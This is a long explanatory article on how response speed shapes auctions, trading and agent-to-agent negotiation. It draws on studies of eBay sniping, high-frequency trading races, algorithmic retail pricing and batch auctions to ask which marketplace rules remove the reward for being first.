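A smaller model is often faster and cheaper but makes worse decisions. Jev cost about a forty-sixth as much per game as GPT-6.1 Sol, even though its half-second response time lets it make many more decisions a minute. But a faster model can also cost more. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed replied almost five times as fast as DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and cost about ten times as much per game. Speed alone doesn't account for that difference in cost, because they are different models and the faster one has time for more replies in each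 game.

An owner can also use a slow model to prepare a faster one in advance. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol study Jev's failures between games, try out corrections in paused games and write instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's average score in running games rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with no calls to the slower model during play. The improvement depended on this practice. When GPT-6.1 Sol wrote instructions from the failures alone, without either model practising, Jev's score fell slightly, to 13.08.

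In November 2026, *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He) took this idea further by removing the model from the final system. The researchers gave language models 27 control problems, such as balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing blackjack. For each problem, the model repeatedly tested and rewrote a short program, which then acted without the model. Claude Opus 5's programs scored an average of 0.728 out of 1, compared with 0.204 for the starting programs and 0.656 for the best conventional machine-learning method in the study.

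Opus 5 needed 23 hours to write the programs, which then completed all the tests in 96 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor. A decision model that chose every action afresh took nearly 74 hours on a graphics card and scored 0.239. A program can therefore be both faster and better than a model that acts in real time, at least when the rules of the task don't change.

Mara's agent could prepare for a hurried sale in a similar way. The night before, it could look up prices and write a rule that accepts anything under $230, answers a higher price with $220 and never goes above $300. The next day the rule would reply in milliseconds. It would resemble the concession formulas of the 1990s, with a language model choosing the numbers. But Zheng and colleagues tested control tasks, where a program can practise against the exact rules it will face. Tom's agent may behave in ways that no simulation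 included, and a fixed rule would miss a remark that Tom is moving house on Friday unless it was written to look for one. Mara could keep the slow model available for messages the rule doesn't cover, but she would have to wait for it when judgement matters most.

Preparation is also easier to justify for someone who makes the same deal many times. A shop that sells thousands of identical bicycles can spread 23 hours of computing over all of them and improve its program after each sale. Mara buys one bicycle, so she would probably need a shopping service that prepares strategies for many buyers.

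## What did last-second bidding in online auctions show?

By 1999, eBay users could set a maximum price in advance, and the site would bid for them as soon as a rival bid. Many people still waited until the final seconds, even though automatic bidding should have made timing nearly irrelevant. Field experiments suggest that they gained little by waiting.

### Leaving a maximum with the site

eBay calls its system proxy bidding. Suppose Tom auctions his bicycle with an opening price of $200 and a minimum raise of $5, and Mara enters $300. The site keeps her maximum secret and bids only as much as it needs to keep her in the lead. If the best rival maximum is $270, she pays $275.

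*The Timing of Bids in Internet Auctions* (Ockenfels and Roth, 2002) starts from a simpler format, the sealed second-price auction, in which everyone submits one secret bid and the winner pays the second-highest. The best bid is the most the item is worth to you, because your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay if you do. If Mara bid $280 on eBay for a bicycle worth $300 to her and a rival bid $290, she would lose it when she could have had it for $295. If she bid $320 and the rival bid $310, she would pay $315, more than the bicycle is worth to her.

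By this reasoning it shouldn't matter when she bids, except that the earlier of two equal bids wins. eBay advised users to enter their true maximum early and promised that "the outcome would not be based on time".

### Why bidders waited anyway

eBay's advice works if everyone follows it, but in one set of eBay auctions that Ockenfels and Roth studied, 38% of bidders bid at least twice. Most of the repeat bidders raised their maximum after someone outbid them. Some may have mistaken the auction for a traditional one where the winner pays the full amount of the winning bid.

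Suppose Leo would pay up to $330 for Tom's bicycle. He bids $210 and plans to raise his bid in steps, only when he loses the lead. The auction ends at a fixed time, a rule known as a hard close.

| Leo's bidding | Mara's bidding | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters $210, raises when outbid | Enters $300 on the first day | Leo | $305 |
| Enters $210, raises when outbid | Enters $300 five seconds before the close | Mara | $215 |
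| Enters $330 on the first day | Enters $300 at any time | Leo | $305 |

Mara gains $85 instead of nothing by sniping (bidding in the last seconds), and Tom receives $90 less. The bicycle also goes to the person who values it less, so the total surplus is $100 instead of $130. If Leo's limit were $270, Mara would win either way, and sniping would only lower the price from $275 to $215.

Leo could have protected himself without being fast. If he had entered $330 on the first day, the site would have automatically raised his bid in response to Mara's late one. Mara doesn't need quick reactions either, since software can send her bid at a set time.

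Some snipers bid late to hide what they know. Ockenfels and Roth imagine a dealer who can tell that a coin is genuine and would pay $100 for it, and a collector who can't tell but would pay $110 for a genuine one. If the dealer bid early, the collector would learn that the coin is real and could outbid the dealer. Ockenfels and Roth also found an antiques auction whose only bid came five seconds before the end, from the email address of a historical museum in Niagara Falls. That looks like an expert hiding its interest, though one auction isn't enough to prove the motive.

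Bidders may also wait to avoid a price war. Suppose two people each value a coin at $100 and the minimum bid is $1. If both enter $100 early, the winner pays about $100 and neither gains anything. If both wait until the last second, one bid may fail to arrive, and the other bidder gets the coin for $1. Each holds back because an early bid would provoke the other to bid at once.

This form of tacit collusion depends on unreliable connections. If each late bid has a 20% chance of failing, a bidder expects to gain 0.8 × 0.2 × $99, or $15.84. The sniping service eSnipe reported that 4.5% of its bids failed in September 2000, which would reduce the expected gain to $4.25. In a later experiment with another service, only 2 of 272 bids failed. At that rate the expected gain is 72 cents, so bidders with better software have little reason to collude this way.

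### Changing only the closing rule

Amazon once ran auctions much like eBay's, but with a soft close. If anyone bid in the last ten minutes, the auction continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid. A late bidder still risked a failed connection, but Leo would have had time to respond.

In *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (2002), Roth and Ockenfels compared 240 auctions on each site from late 1999 and early 2000, half for computers and half for antiques. For Amazon, they measured each bid's lateness against when the auction would have ended without that bid.

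| Auctions whose last bid came | eBay, hard close | Amazon, soft close |
|---|---|---|
| in the last five minutes, computers | 40% | about 3% |
| in the last five minutes, antiques | 59% | about 3% |
| in the last minute, both categories | 37% | 0.4% |
| in the last ten seconds, both categories | 12% | 0% |

The extra sniping in eBay's antiques auctions fits the idea that experts bid late to hide what they knew. More experienced bidders also bid later on eBay but, if anything, earlier on Amazon, and procrastination doesn't easily explain that difference. Roth and Ockenfels surveyed people who had sniped on eBay. Only about one in five responded, and 91% of those said they planned to bid late. Most of these wanted to avoid a bidding war or keep the price down.

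The two sites also differed in size and perhaps in the people they attracted. In *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005) assigned people to closing rules at random to remove these differences. In each auction, two bidders competed for an item worth between $6 and $10 to each of them. They could bid in several early rounds and then once in a late round. Bids within a round were simultaneous, so typing speed had no effect.

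About 40% of bidders used the late round at first. As they gained experience, the groups moved apart.

| Closing rule | Chance that a late bid arrives | Late bidders by the 18th auction | Price before the late round, as a share of the final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft close | 80% | about 10% | over 90% |
| Hard close | 80% | 50% | about 70% |
| Hard close | 100% | 80% | under 50% |

The closing rule alone was therefore enough to produce sniping. Bidders also sniped more when late bids were certain to arrive. This is evidence against tacit collusion, which works only if some late bids fail, and suggests that people were mostly exploiting rivals who bid step by step. Duffy and Ünver (2007) studied the same puzzle in *Internet Auctions with Artificial Adaptive Agents*, using simulated bidders whose strategies evolved over repeated auctions.

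The soft close produced slightly higher revenue, and the person who valued the item more won slightly more often. But when late bids always arrived, sniping did little to keep that person from winning once bidders had experience. In the second half of that treatment, the person with the higher value won 98% of the time, compared with 88% when a fifth of late bids failed. By then most people were bidding close to their true value in the late round, which had become a sealed second-price auction. So the item is most likely to go to the person who values it less when snipers bid against people who raise their bids step by step, or when the connection is unreliable.

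### How much did sniping gain?

Ely and Hossain (2006), in *Sniping and Squatting in Auction Markets*, tested sniping in 566 eBay auctions for new DVDs. They chose a value for each film and bid that amount either on the first day or in the last five seconds, alternating between the two as auctions appeared. They measured their gain in each auction as the chosen value minus the price including shipping, or zero if they lost.

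Sniping increased the average gain by about 18 cents on DVDs that Ely and Hossain valued at $14.05 on average. This small effect is uncertain because it was statistically significant only after they adjusted for similarities within each of the experiment's two runs, and two groups are very few for such an adjustment.

The average was small because two larger effects nearly cancelled out. Rivals' final bids were about $1.60 lower when Ely and Hossain sniped, because an early bid provoked step-by-step bidders into raising theirs. But early bids also deterred rivals, and Ely and Hossain faced an average of 2.48 rival bidders when they bid early and 3.90 when they sniped. Someone who sees competition for one copy of a DVD can easily bid on another, so early bidding should deter fewer rivals when an item is unique.

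Gray and Reiley (2004), in *Measuring the Benefits to Sniping on eBay*, bid on pairs of identical items from the same seller. They bid on one item days ahead and bid the same amount on the other ten seconds before the end. In the 59 pairs they could analyse, the price was 2.54% lower with the late bid. The 95% confidence interval runs from 9.25% lower to 4.17% higher, so the true effect could be zero.

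Gray and Reiley bid roughly the retail price or the price-guide value to win nearly every auction, and dropped the pairs where someone outbid them. They could therefore measure whether sniping lowered the price, but not whether it improved the chance of winning, which was the clearer benefit for Ely and Hossain. After adjusting for differences between auctions, Ely and Hossain were 9 to 13 percentage points more likely to win when they sniped. The two results are compatible, and neither team changed its conclusion in the published version (Ely and Hossain 2009; Gray and Reiley 2013).

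Sniping may hurt other people more than it benefits the sniper. In the DVD auctions, it reduced the seller's revenue by 31 to 40 cents. Backus, Blake, Masterov and Tadelis (2015) estimated in *Is Sniping a Problem for Online Auction Markets?* that losing to a last-second bid made new eBay bidders 4% to 18% less likely to return. A marketplace therefore has its own reason to discourage sniping, even if each snipe involves only a few cents.

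### Extending the auction or ending it at random

A soft close gives a step-by-step bidder time to answer, but the auction may run late. Suppose Mara has just taken the lead at $215. She and Leo then keep outbidding each other by $5 until Leo wins at $300, Mara's limit. That takes 17 more bids. If each waits almost ten minutes before every bid, the auction lasts about three more hours. Agents that reply in six seconds would finish the same bidding in under two minutes, and the auction would close after ten minutes without a new bid.

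Faster agents could therefore make soft closes less tedious, because the extension only has to be longer than the slowest bidder's response time. Ten minutes is enough for GPT-6 Astra even at maximum effort, but not for an agent that needs approval for each raise from an owner who is asleep.

Experts lose some protection under a soft close because other bidders have time to copy them. Experts may prefer to bid elsewhere, so Roth and Ockenfels did not conclude that every seller should choose a soft close.

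Another remedy is to hide the closing time. In a candle auction, which English sellers used in the seventeenth century, bidding ended when a candle went out. Polkadot, a blockchain network, revived the idea in 2021 to auction places on its network. Bidding lasted about a week. The network then randomly picked a moment from the last five days and awarded the place to whoever was leading at that moment.

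Late bids are a particular problem in blockchain auctions because pending bids are often public, and someone who can influence the order of transactions may be able to see a bid and place a higher one ahead of it. In *Blockchains, Front-Running, and Candle Auctions*, Häfner and Stewart (2021) studied candle auctions, which close at a random time, as a defence. A bidder who waits until the last possible moment will probably miss the close.

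The drawback of a random close is that luck helps decide the winner. Suppose an auction is equally likely to close at any moment in its final hour. Mara bids $300 at the start of that hour, and Leo needs six minutes to notice and bid $330. There is a 10% chance that the auction will close first and Mara will win, even though Leo would have paid more. If Leo's agent responded in six seconds, the chance would be about one in 600. A random close therefore discourages waiting but still rewards quick replies. Leo could avoid the risk by bidding $330 before the hour began.

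Ockenfels and Roth also suggested that eBay could accept last-minute bids in advance and count them all together just after the close. Every bid would arrive, and nobody could react to it. But if everyone used the option, the auction would become a sealed-bid auction, and sellers might lose the higher bids people make when they see how much others want an item.

### Will an agent hand over its real limit?

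Language-model agents also snipe. In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put bidders built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models into simulated eBay-style auctions for a used iPhone. With a hard close, the agents often waited until the last moment to bid, without being told to. A soft close greatly reduced this. In the paper's later version, *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), the winning bid also came substantially earlier with a soft close.

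The agents were worse at stating a maximum. In sealed second-price auctions for items worth up to $40, only 18.7% of their bids equalled the item's value to them, and the average gap was $6.26. They did better when the price rose step by step and they only had to decide when to drop out. The average gap fell to $1.83, not counting the winners, who never had to drop out. People show a similar pattern.

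Some agents deliberately bid less than the item was worth to them. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), keeping a profit margin was the main idea in 63% of the plans that Google's Gemini made for sealed second-price auctions, 38% of GPT-4o's and 37% of Claude's, but only 2% of those by Gemma, another Google model. The agents that bid low seem to have missed that a lower bid doesn't reduce the price they pay in this format. Agents that planned to bid below value almost always did, by $1.84 on average.

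Mara's agent could make the same mistake by entering $285 when her limit is $300. If Leo's maximum were $290, she would lose a bicycle she could have bought for $295, no matter how fast her agent was. She could avoid this by giving her limit directly to the marketplace, or by telling her agent to enter it unchanged.

She would have to trust the marketplace to keep the number secret and Tom not to bid against her from a second account. He could push the price close to $300 by raising his false bids in small steps, although he might go too far and win his own bicycle. Bidding late protects her from this and from Leo's step-by-step bidding.

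Under a soft close, waiting gives her little protection, so she can enter $300 on the first day and leave it there. With a hard close, she may do slightly better by having her agent choose the amount in advance and schedule the bid for the last few seconds. If Leo's agent also enters his full $330, he wins and pays $305, no matter who bids first.

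## What did the speed race in financial markets cost, and does the lesson carry over?

Unlike an online auction, which sells one item and then ends, a stock exchange trades the same shares all day, and firms leave standing offers that anyone can accept. When news makes an offer's price out of date, trading firms race to accept it before its owner can withdraw it. This race costs investors very little per trade but billions of dollars a year worldwide. Agents that post standing offers to many buyers could end up in a similar race. Agents that bargain in private are less exposed to it, although speed can raise prices in another way, as in online shops.

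### How an exchange decides who trades

Most exchanges keep a continuous order book, a list of every standing offer to buy or sell a share. To trade immediately, a trader accepts the best offer on the other side. If two offers have the same price, the exchange fills the older one first, a rule called time priority. It also handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival.

Suppose a share is worth $100, and a trading firm offers to sell it at $100.10 or buy it at $99.90. The 20-cent gap is the spread, and it pays the firm for being ready to trade. An investor who buys a share and later sells it at these prices loses 20 cents.

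Exchanges inherited these rules from human traders, for whom a millionth of a second made no difference. Computers can compete over intervals that short.

### Racing to accept a stale offer

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim showed that these rules reward speed even if every firm sees the news at the same moment. In the example, their model works as follows:

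1. The price of a related asset jumps, and every trading firm can tell that the share is now worth $101.
2. The offer to sell at $100.10 is now stale, so the firm that made it sends a message to cancel it.
3. Every other fast firm sends a message to buy at $100.10.
4. The exchange acts on the message that arrives first. If there are ten equally fast firms, including the owner of the offer, the owner has a one in ten chance of cancelling in time.
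5. If it fails, another firm buys a $101 share for $100.10. That firm gains 90 cents and the owner loses 90 cents.

The owner usually loses because it is one firm racing against nine. It has to widen the spread to recover the loss from ordinary investors.

Suppose each piece of news moves the value by $1, up or down, and nine investors trade between one piece of news and the next. The firm making the offers earns 10 cents from each investor, or 90 cents in total. When news arrives, the firm has a nine in ten chance of losing 90 cents, an average loss of 81 cents, so it makes 9 cents on average. Each of the other firms has a one in ten chance of gaining 90 cents, so it also makes 9 cents on average.

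The spread settles where making offers and sniping them are equally profitable. If h is half the spread, J the size of the price jump, k the number of investors per piece of news and N the number of fast firms, then

k·h − (J − h)·(N − 1)/N = (J − h)/N

which simplifies to h = J/(k + 1). With J = $1 and k = 9, h is 10 cents. The number of firms cancels out. If there were only two, the owner would save its offer half the time, but it would still charge 10 cents because it could earn just as much by sniping its rival.

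If nobody could snipe, competition in this simplified example would push the spread to zero. Real spreads would not disappear, because firms that make offers also lose money to traders with private information.

Now suppose a faster connection costs 5 cents per piece of news. The table shows what one of the ten firms would earn, in cents per piece of news, if the spread stayed the same.

| | Other firms keep the old connection | Other firms buy the faster one |
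|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps the old connection | 9 | 0 |
| This firm buys the faster one | 85 | 4 |

Each firm does better by buying a connection, whatever the others do. But when all ten buy, each keeps 4 cents instead of 9, and none has an advantage over the others. They would all gain by agreeing to stop, but each would then have a reason to break the agreement. New firms can also join as long as they cover their costs. With 18 firms, each takes in 5 cents and spends 5 cents, so all 90 cents that investors paid goes to connections.

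### Faster races for the same prize

Real firms have bought much more expensive connections. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, mentions a private project from 2010 that cost $300 million. The project, a cable between Chicago and New York, shortened the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, according to Budish, Cramton and Shim. Microwave links soon made the cable too slow for the fastest traders.

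Budish and his co-authors studied one trade that depends on this route. A futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York both follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. When one price moves, a trader can briefly profit by buying the cheaper asset and selling the other. Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, while the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded.

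Competition among trading firms raised the speed needed to earn the profit but, unlike in most industries, did not reduce the profit, because its size depends on how far prices jump, not on how quickly firms respond. The number of opportunities also rose and fell with market volatility and showed no sign of being reduced by competition.

Budish, Cramton and Shim estimate that this trade is worth about $75 million a year. It involves only one pair of assets among thousands, so its profit gives little indication of the total across all pairs.

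### What the failed messages showed

Public trading records list only the offers, cancellations and trades that go through. They leave out a firm's attempt to snipe an offer if it arrives too late, so they show who won a race without revealing that other firms were competing. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) identified the losers using the London Stock Exchange's complete message data, which include failed attempts. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, where two of the three researchers worked, required the exchange to provide the data. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages and cover the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

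Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants tried to accept or cancel offers at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed. Shares in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than two pairs of messages a day would have come that close together.

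The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). All the races in a typical FTSE 100 share took up about 0.04 seconds of the trading day, but 22% of its trading happened in them. In about 4% of races, the exchange's equipment reordered the messages and the later one won.

As in the model, owners usually lost, cancelling in time in only about 10% of races. The average race had 3.3 participants, so an owner racing on equal terms would have won about 30% of the time. But many owners didn't try to cancel during the race. Firms outside the fastest six had made 58%, by value, of the offers that others accepted in races, and they tried to cancel during the race only 8% of the time, compared with 35% for the fastest six.

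The average race was worth only about £2. The races cost 0.42 basis points across all trading, or 42 pence for every £10,000 traded. If only the trades outside races bear the cost, it rises to 53 pence. Investors paid about £3.17 per £10,000 through the spread, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would reduce this cost by about 17%.

The estimate depends heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. The main analysis used a window that averaged about 200 microseconds and varied with how quickly the exchange responded.

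| Longest gap allowed | Races per FTSE 100 share per day | Cost per £10,000 traded | Fall in trading costs without races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 microseconds | 389 | 26p | 9.5% |
| Main analysis | 537 | 42p | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 720 | 60p | 28% |
| 3,000 microseconds | 800 | 74p | 42% |

A longer time window for identifying races captures slower firms that were competing, but it may also include a firm that had worked something out before the others. The evidence that races were common is therefore stronger than the evidence for any single estimate of their cost.

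Aquilina and colleagues put the total cost of the speed race at about £60 million a year in Britain. Extending the estimate to share trading worldwide gives around $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion for 2018. The worldwide figure assumes that other exchanges are like London's, and it leaves out currencies, bonds and futures. A household saving for retirement would hardly notice the cost, but a fund that trades £1 billion of shares outside the races pays about £53,000.

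These figures measure the prize, not how much firms spend to win it. In the model, firms keep joining the race until their combined spending on speed equals the prize. In London, six firms won 82% of the races, which suggests that joining was difficult and that the winners may have kept some of the prize. Any money they kept was a transfer from investors, while the money they spent on getting ahead of each other was wasted.

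### The defence of fast traders

Romero reports that defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more efficient and buying and selling easier. They have good evidence that automation reduced trading costs. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied the New York Stock Exchange's introduction of automatic quote updates in 2003, a few groups of shares at a time. Automated trading increased, and spreads on large companies' shares narrowed.

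Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic markets are cheaper overall than the human-run markets they replaced. But most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Cutting delays from minutes to milliseconds could have helped investors a great deal even if cutting them from milliseconds to microseconds did not.

Much also depends on how a firm uses its speed. A firm that can cancel quickly loses less to snipers, so it can offer a narrower spread. Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues (2015), in *Trading Fast and Slow*, studied an optional faster connection at the Stockholm exchange. The buyers were mainly firms that made offers to other traders. They used it to avoid being sniped, and trading became cheaper even for firms that had not upgraded.

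When rain and snow between Chicago and New York disrupted microwave links, the fastest traders temporarily lost their advantage. Shkilko and Sokolov (2020) found in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* that trading costs fell during these disruptions.

The two results are compatible if the Stockholm upgrade mostly helped firms protect their offers and the microwave links mostly helped firms snipe them. In London, two of the six fastest firms supplied more in races than they took, while the other four took five times as much as they supplied. An exchange that sells a faster connection can't easily restrict it to firms that mostly supply, and even those firms need some of their speed only because others are trying to snipe their offers.

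Defenders can also argue that fast trading makes prices more accurate. The added accuracy has some value, but few investors would decide differently because a price in New York caught up with the price in Chicago in 7 milliseconds instead of 97.

### Shops that reprice at different speeds

Online shops also make standing offers to everyone, but their customers rarely race each other to buy. Speed matters because sellers respond to each other's prices. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that these responses can raise prices even when the sellers don't collude.

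Brown and MacKay recorded hourly prices for allergy medicines at five large American online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. The table compares the average prices of identical products and does not name the retailers.

| Retailer | How often it could change prices | Average price compared with retailer A |
|---|---|---|
| A | Within the hour | – |
| B | Within the hour | 7% higher |
| C | Daily | 10% higher |
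| D | Weekly | 28% higher |
| E | Weekly | 33% higher |

In the three days after retailer D changed the price of a product, A changed its own price for that product 13% more often than usual, and B did so 34% more often. This suggests that their software was monitoring D's prices.

Prices at all the shops may have been higher than if everyone had repriced at the same speed, even though the fast retailers were cheapest. An invented example shows why. Two shops each pay $10 for a box of tablets. Each sells 60 boxes a day, minus 10 for every dollar of its own markup and plus 8 for every dollar of its rival's markup.

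If both shops set prices at the same time, each does best with a markup of $3 plus 40% of the other's markup, so both charge $15. In a second case, one shop sets its price on Sunday and the other can respond within the hour.

| | Both set prices together | Slow shop | Fast shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $15.00 | $16.18 | $15.47 |
| Boxes sold per day | 50 each | 42 | 55 |
| Daily profit | $250 each | $259 | $299 |

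The slow shop knows that a price cut will win few customers, because the fast shop will immediately cut its price too. If the slow shop raises its price, the fast shop will follow it part of the way. The slow shop can therefore set a higher price on Sunday with less risk than if its rival couldn't respond. Both shops make more money, and every customer pays more.

The slow shop earns more than it would if it bought equally fast software, so unlike a slower trader on the exchange, it has no reason to catch up. In Brown and MacKay's model, firms that can choose how often to reprice end up with different speeds. Customers bear the loss, rather than the slower firm.

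Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the five retailers and estimated that average prices were 5% higher than they would be if all the firms set prices simultaneously. They also estimated that profits were 10% higher and customers' benefit from buying was 4% lower. These effects are simulated and depend on the model's assumptions. The gaps in the price table are real, but they may partly reflect other differences between the retailers, such as delivery or convenience.

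MacKay and Brown made the same point in a letter to the UK's competition authority, warning that an algorithm can look competitive because it charges less than slower rivals, even as prices rise at every firm. Their later paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), describes a stronger effect, in which a fast firm commits to a lasting rule for responding to its rival. The rule makes high prices the rival's best choice, even if the rival thinks only about today's profit. The fast firm can earn more than it would under full collusion, and customers can end up worse off.

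Something similar could happen with bicycles if Tom and Ines both post public prices. Suppose Ines asks $270 and Tom's agent always asks $5 less. If Ines cuts her price to $250, Tom's agent will ask $245 and she will still lose the sale. She might as well leave her price at $270, in which case Mara pays Tom $265.

Private negotiation would weaken this effect. Ines's agent could offer Mara $250 in a message that Tom's agent can't see, and the discount might win the sale. But if Mara's agent shows every quote to the other seller and asks for a better one, Ines will again have little reason to make a low offer.

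### When would negotiating agents race?

The race on the exchange depends on several conditions. Anyone can accept an offer, an acceptance is binding as soon as it arrives, public news changes the value for everybody, and snipers can resell what they buy. Aquilina and colleagues reserve the term "latency arbitrage" for opportunities so obvious that capturing them is mainly a contest of speed.

A marketplace of agents could meet all of these conditions. Suppose a hotel's agent lists a room at $120, and then a band announces a nearby concert that raises the room's value to $300. Twenty buyers' agents see the news at the same time as the hotel's agent. If all 21 are equally fast, the hotel has less than a 5% chance of withdrawing the room in time, and its expected loss is about $171. If this happens to one room in 200, the hotel has to add about 86 cents to the price of each of the other 199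 to recover the loss.

The added cost is small for each guest, as it is for each investor. But $180 is a large gain for the fastest buyer, so agents that could resell the room would have a reason to buy faster models or write simple rules in advance. If the hotel let only the named guest use a booking, the race would be limited to people who wanted to stay there.

The first races between agents would probably be less close than those in London. GPT-6 Astra takes six seconds to reply, about 75,000 times as long as the average race on the exchange. When agents' response times differ by seconds or minutes, the fastest agent wins nearly every time instead of one time in ten. A small upgrade could then be worth a lot until rivals bought it too.

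A seller has a better chance of withdrawing an outdated offer if it went to only one person. Suppose Tom's agent offers the bicycle to Mara alone at $230, and the rail strike then raises its value to $300. Only Mara's agent can accept, so Tom has a 50% chance of withdrawing the offer in time if the two agents are equally fast, and no outsider has a reason to invest in speed. Tom's agent can also limit the risk by letting the offer expire after ten minutes.

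In bespoke deals, there may be no news with an obvious effect on the price. If a homeowner is negotiating over a kitchen, a rise in the price of oak affects some designs more than others. An agent has to work out whether the builder's quote is out of date, so better judgement may matter more than a quick reply. The homeowner and the builder will also have to deal with each other for months. Accepting an obviously outdated quote could sour that relationship, whereas traders on an exchange usually don't know who they are trading with.

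Speed matters even less when several parties have to agree, because the deal has to wait for the slowest one. If the kitchen also needs an electrician who is asleep for eight hours, it makes no difference whether the builder's agent replies in six seconds or three minutes.

These differences make a trading-style race less likely in private talks, but some speed advantages could still be large. In London, the average race was worth about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest step by which a price can change. Tom and Mara, by contrast, are dividing $100, and a faster agent could win Tom much of it if a deadline or a rival buyer puts Mara under pressure.

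### High-frequency negotiation

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect people to want their assistants to negotiate at ever higher frequency to get better deals. They call this "high-frequency negotiation" and think it could become as important to future societies as high-frequency trading is today.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the extra computing could be seen as effort spent on reconciling people's preferences, a possible benefit that sniping lacks. In one of their examples, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation, but one user cares more about the beach and the other about public transport. The assistants could bargain until one gives way in return for a payment, which it can spend on something its user cares about more.

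Sniping a stale offer only moves money from one firm to another, but an extra round of bargaining can increase the surplus. If delivering the bicycle would cost Tom $5 and is worth $20 to Mara, a round in which the agents discover this adds $15. They don't need to be especially quick to find it, since at six seconds a message they can complete 20 rounds in four minutes. Once they have found all the worthwhile trades, paying for more rounds would mostly be an attempt to get a larger share of the surplus.

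Tomašev and colleagues also worry that frequent negotiation would widen the gap between people with good agents and people with poor ones. They cite Zhu and colleagues, whose results reflect an advantage in capability, not speed. But the concern doesn't depend on speed, because an agent that gains $2 more per deal is $2,000 ahead after 1,000 deals even if it is slower.

They also point to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed within minutes, and warn that a crash among agents could spread to the rest of the economy. The role of fast traders in 2010 is less clear than the comparison suggests. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that a large automated selling program was running at the time, and that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell.

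Simple pricing rules can go wrong without any such shock. Brown and MacKay recount how two Amazon sellers priced a book by formula, one at 0.9983 times the other's price and the other at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost nearly $24 million. From a starting price of $50, reaching that level would take about 55 rounds. At one round a day, the sellers would have almost eight weeks to notice. If they used agents that each took six seconds to reprice, they would have 11 minutes.

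To reduce inequality, Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents could use to bid for shared resources. These could include computing power and priority for their tasks, so people could in effect bid for speed. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid more effectively even with equal budgets. People without agents would need some other way to take part.

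## Which marketplace rules remove the reward for being first?

A marketplace can take away the value of speed by treating messages that arrive at different times as simultaneous. It can also delay some messages, shuffle their order or sell first place to the highest bidder. Exchanges, booking systems and blockchains have tried versions of most of these rules, and traders and scalpers have found ways around several of them. Rules that take a fraction of a second in share trading can take minutes when agents reason in text.

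### Collecting offers in batches

In a frequent batch auction, an exchange collects orders for a fixed interval and then matches them all at a single price. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed an auction every second in the 2013 version of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* and suggested one every tenth of a second in the version published in 2015.

Suppose each batch lasts B seconds, news arrives at a random moment, and one agent's message arrives g seconds after another's. The gap matters only if a batch closes between the two messages. If g is less than B, this happens in a fraction g/B of cases. In the remaining cases, both messages land in the same batch and count as simultaneous.

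| Gap between the two agents | Length of a batch | Cases in which the gap matters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 microseconds | 100 milliseconds | 0.1% |
| 17 seconds | 1 minute | 28% |
| 17 seconds | 10 minutes | 2.8% |
| 198 seconds | 10 minutes | 33% |
| 198 seconds | 2 hours | 2.8% |

The 17-second gap is roughly the difference between GPT-6.1 Sol and MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed in Pan and colleagues' games. The 198-second gap is the difference between GPT-6 Astra at low and maximum effort. An investor would never notice a tenth-of-a-second wait, but a shopper might well notice a ten-minute one.

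Batching also makes traders compete on price. In the last section's example, the fastest sniper bought a $101 share for $100.10. In a batch, a sniper that bids $100.10 loses to one that bids $100.50, so competing bids push the price towards $101. Because everyone trades at the auction price, the owner gets about $101 even if it never cancels its offer. This works only if at least two snipers are in the same batch, since a lone sniper has no reason to bid more than $100.10.

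The same procedure works for bicycles. Say a marketplace closes a batch every ten minutes, and Mara's agent posts a request at 12:02. A third seller, Omar, has joined Tom and Ines, and he would accept $225 or more.

1. Ines's agent offers $270 at 12:02:06.
2. Omar's agent offers $255 at 12:03.
3. Tom's agent, running at maximum effort, offers $240 at 12:05:24.
4. At 12:10 the marketplace opens all three offers and gives the sale to Tom. If two sellers had offered $240, it would have drawn lots between them.

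As in the noon example, Mara pays $240 instead of $270 because her agent doesn't take the first reply. But if she had posted her request at 12:08, Tom's offer would have arrived at 12:11:24 and missed the batch, and she would have bought from Omar for $255. The marketplace could avoid this by starting a ten-minute window whenever a request arrives. Among agents that can answer within ten minutes, answering faster would then give no advantage, so the g/B calculation matters only for batches that run on a fixed clock.

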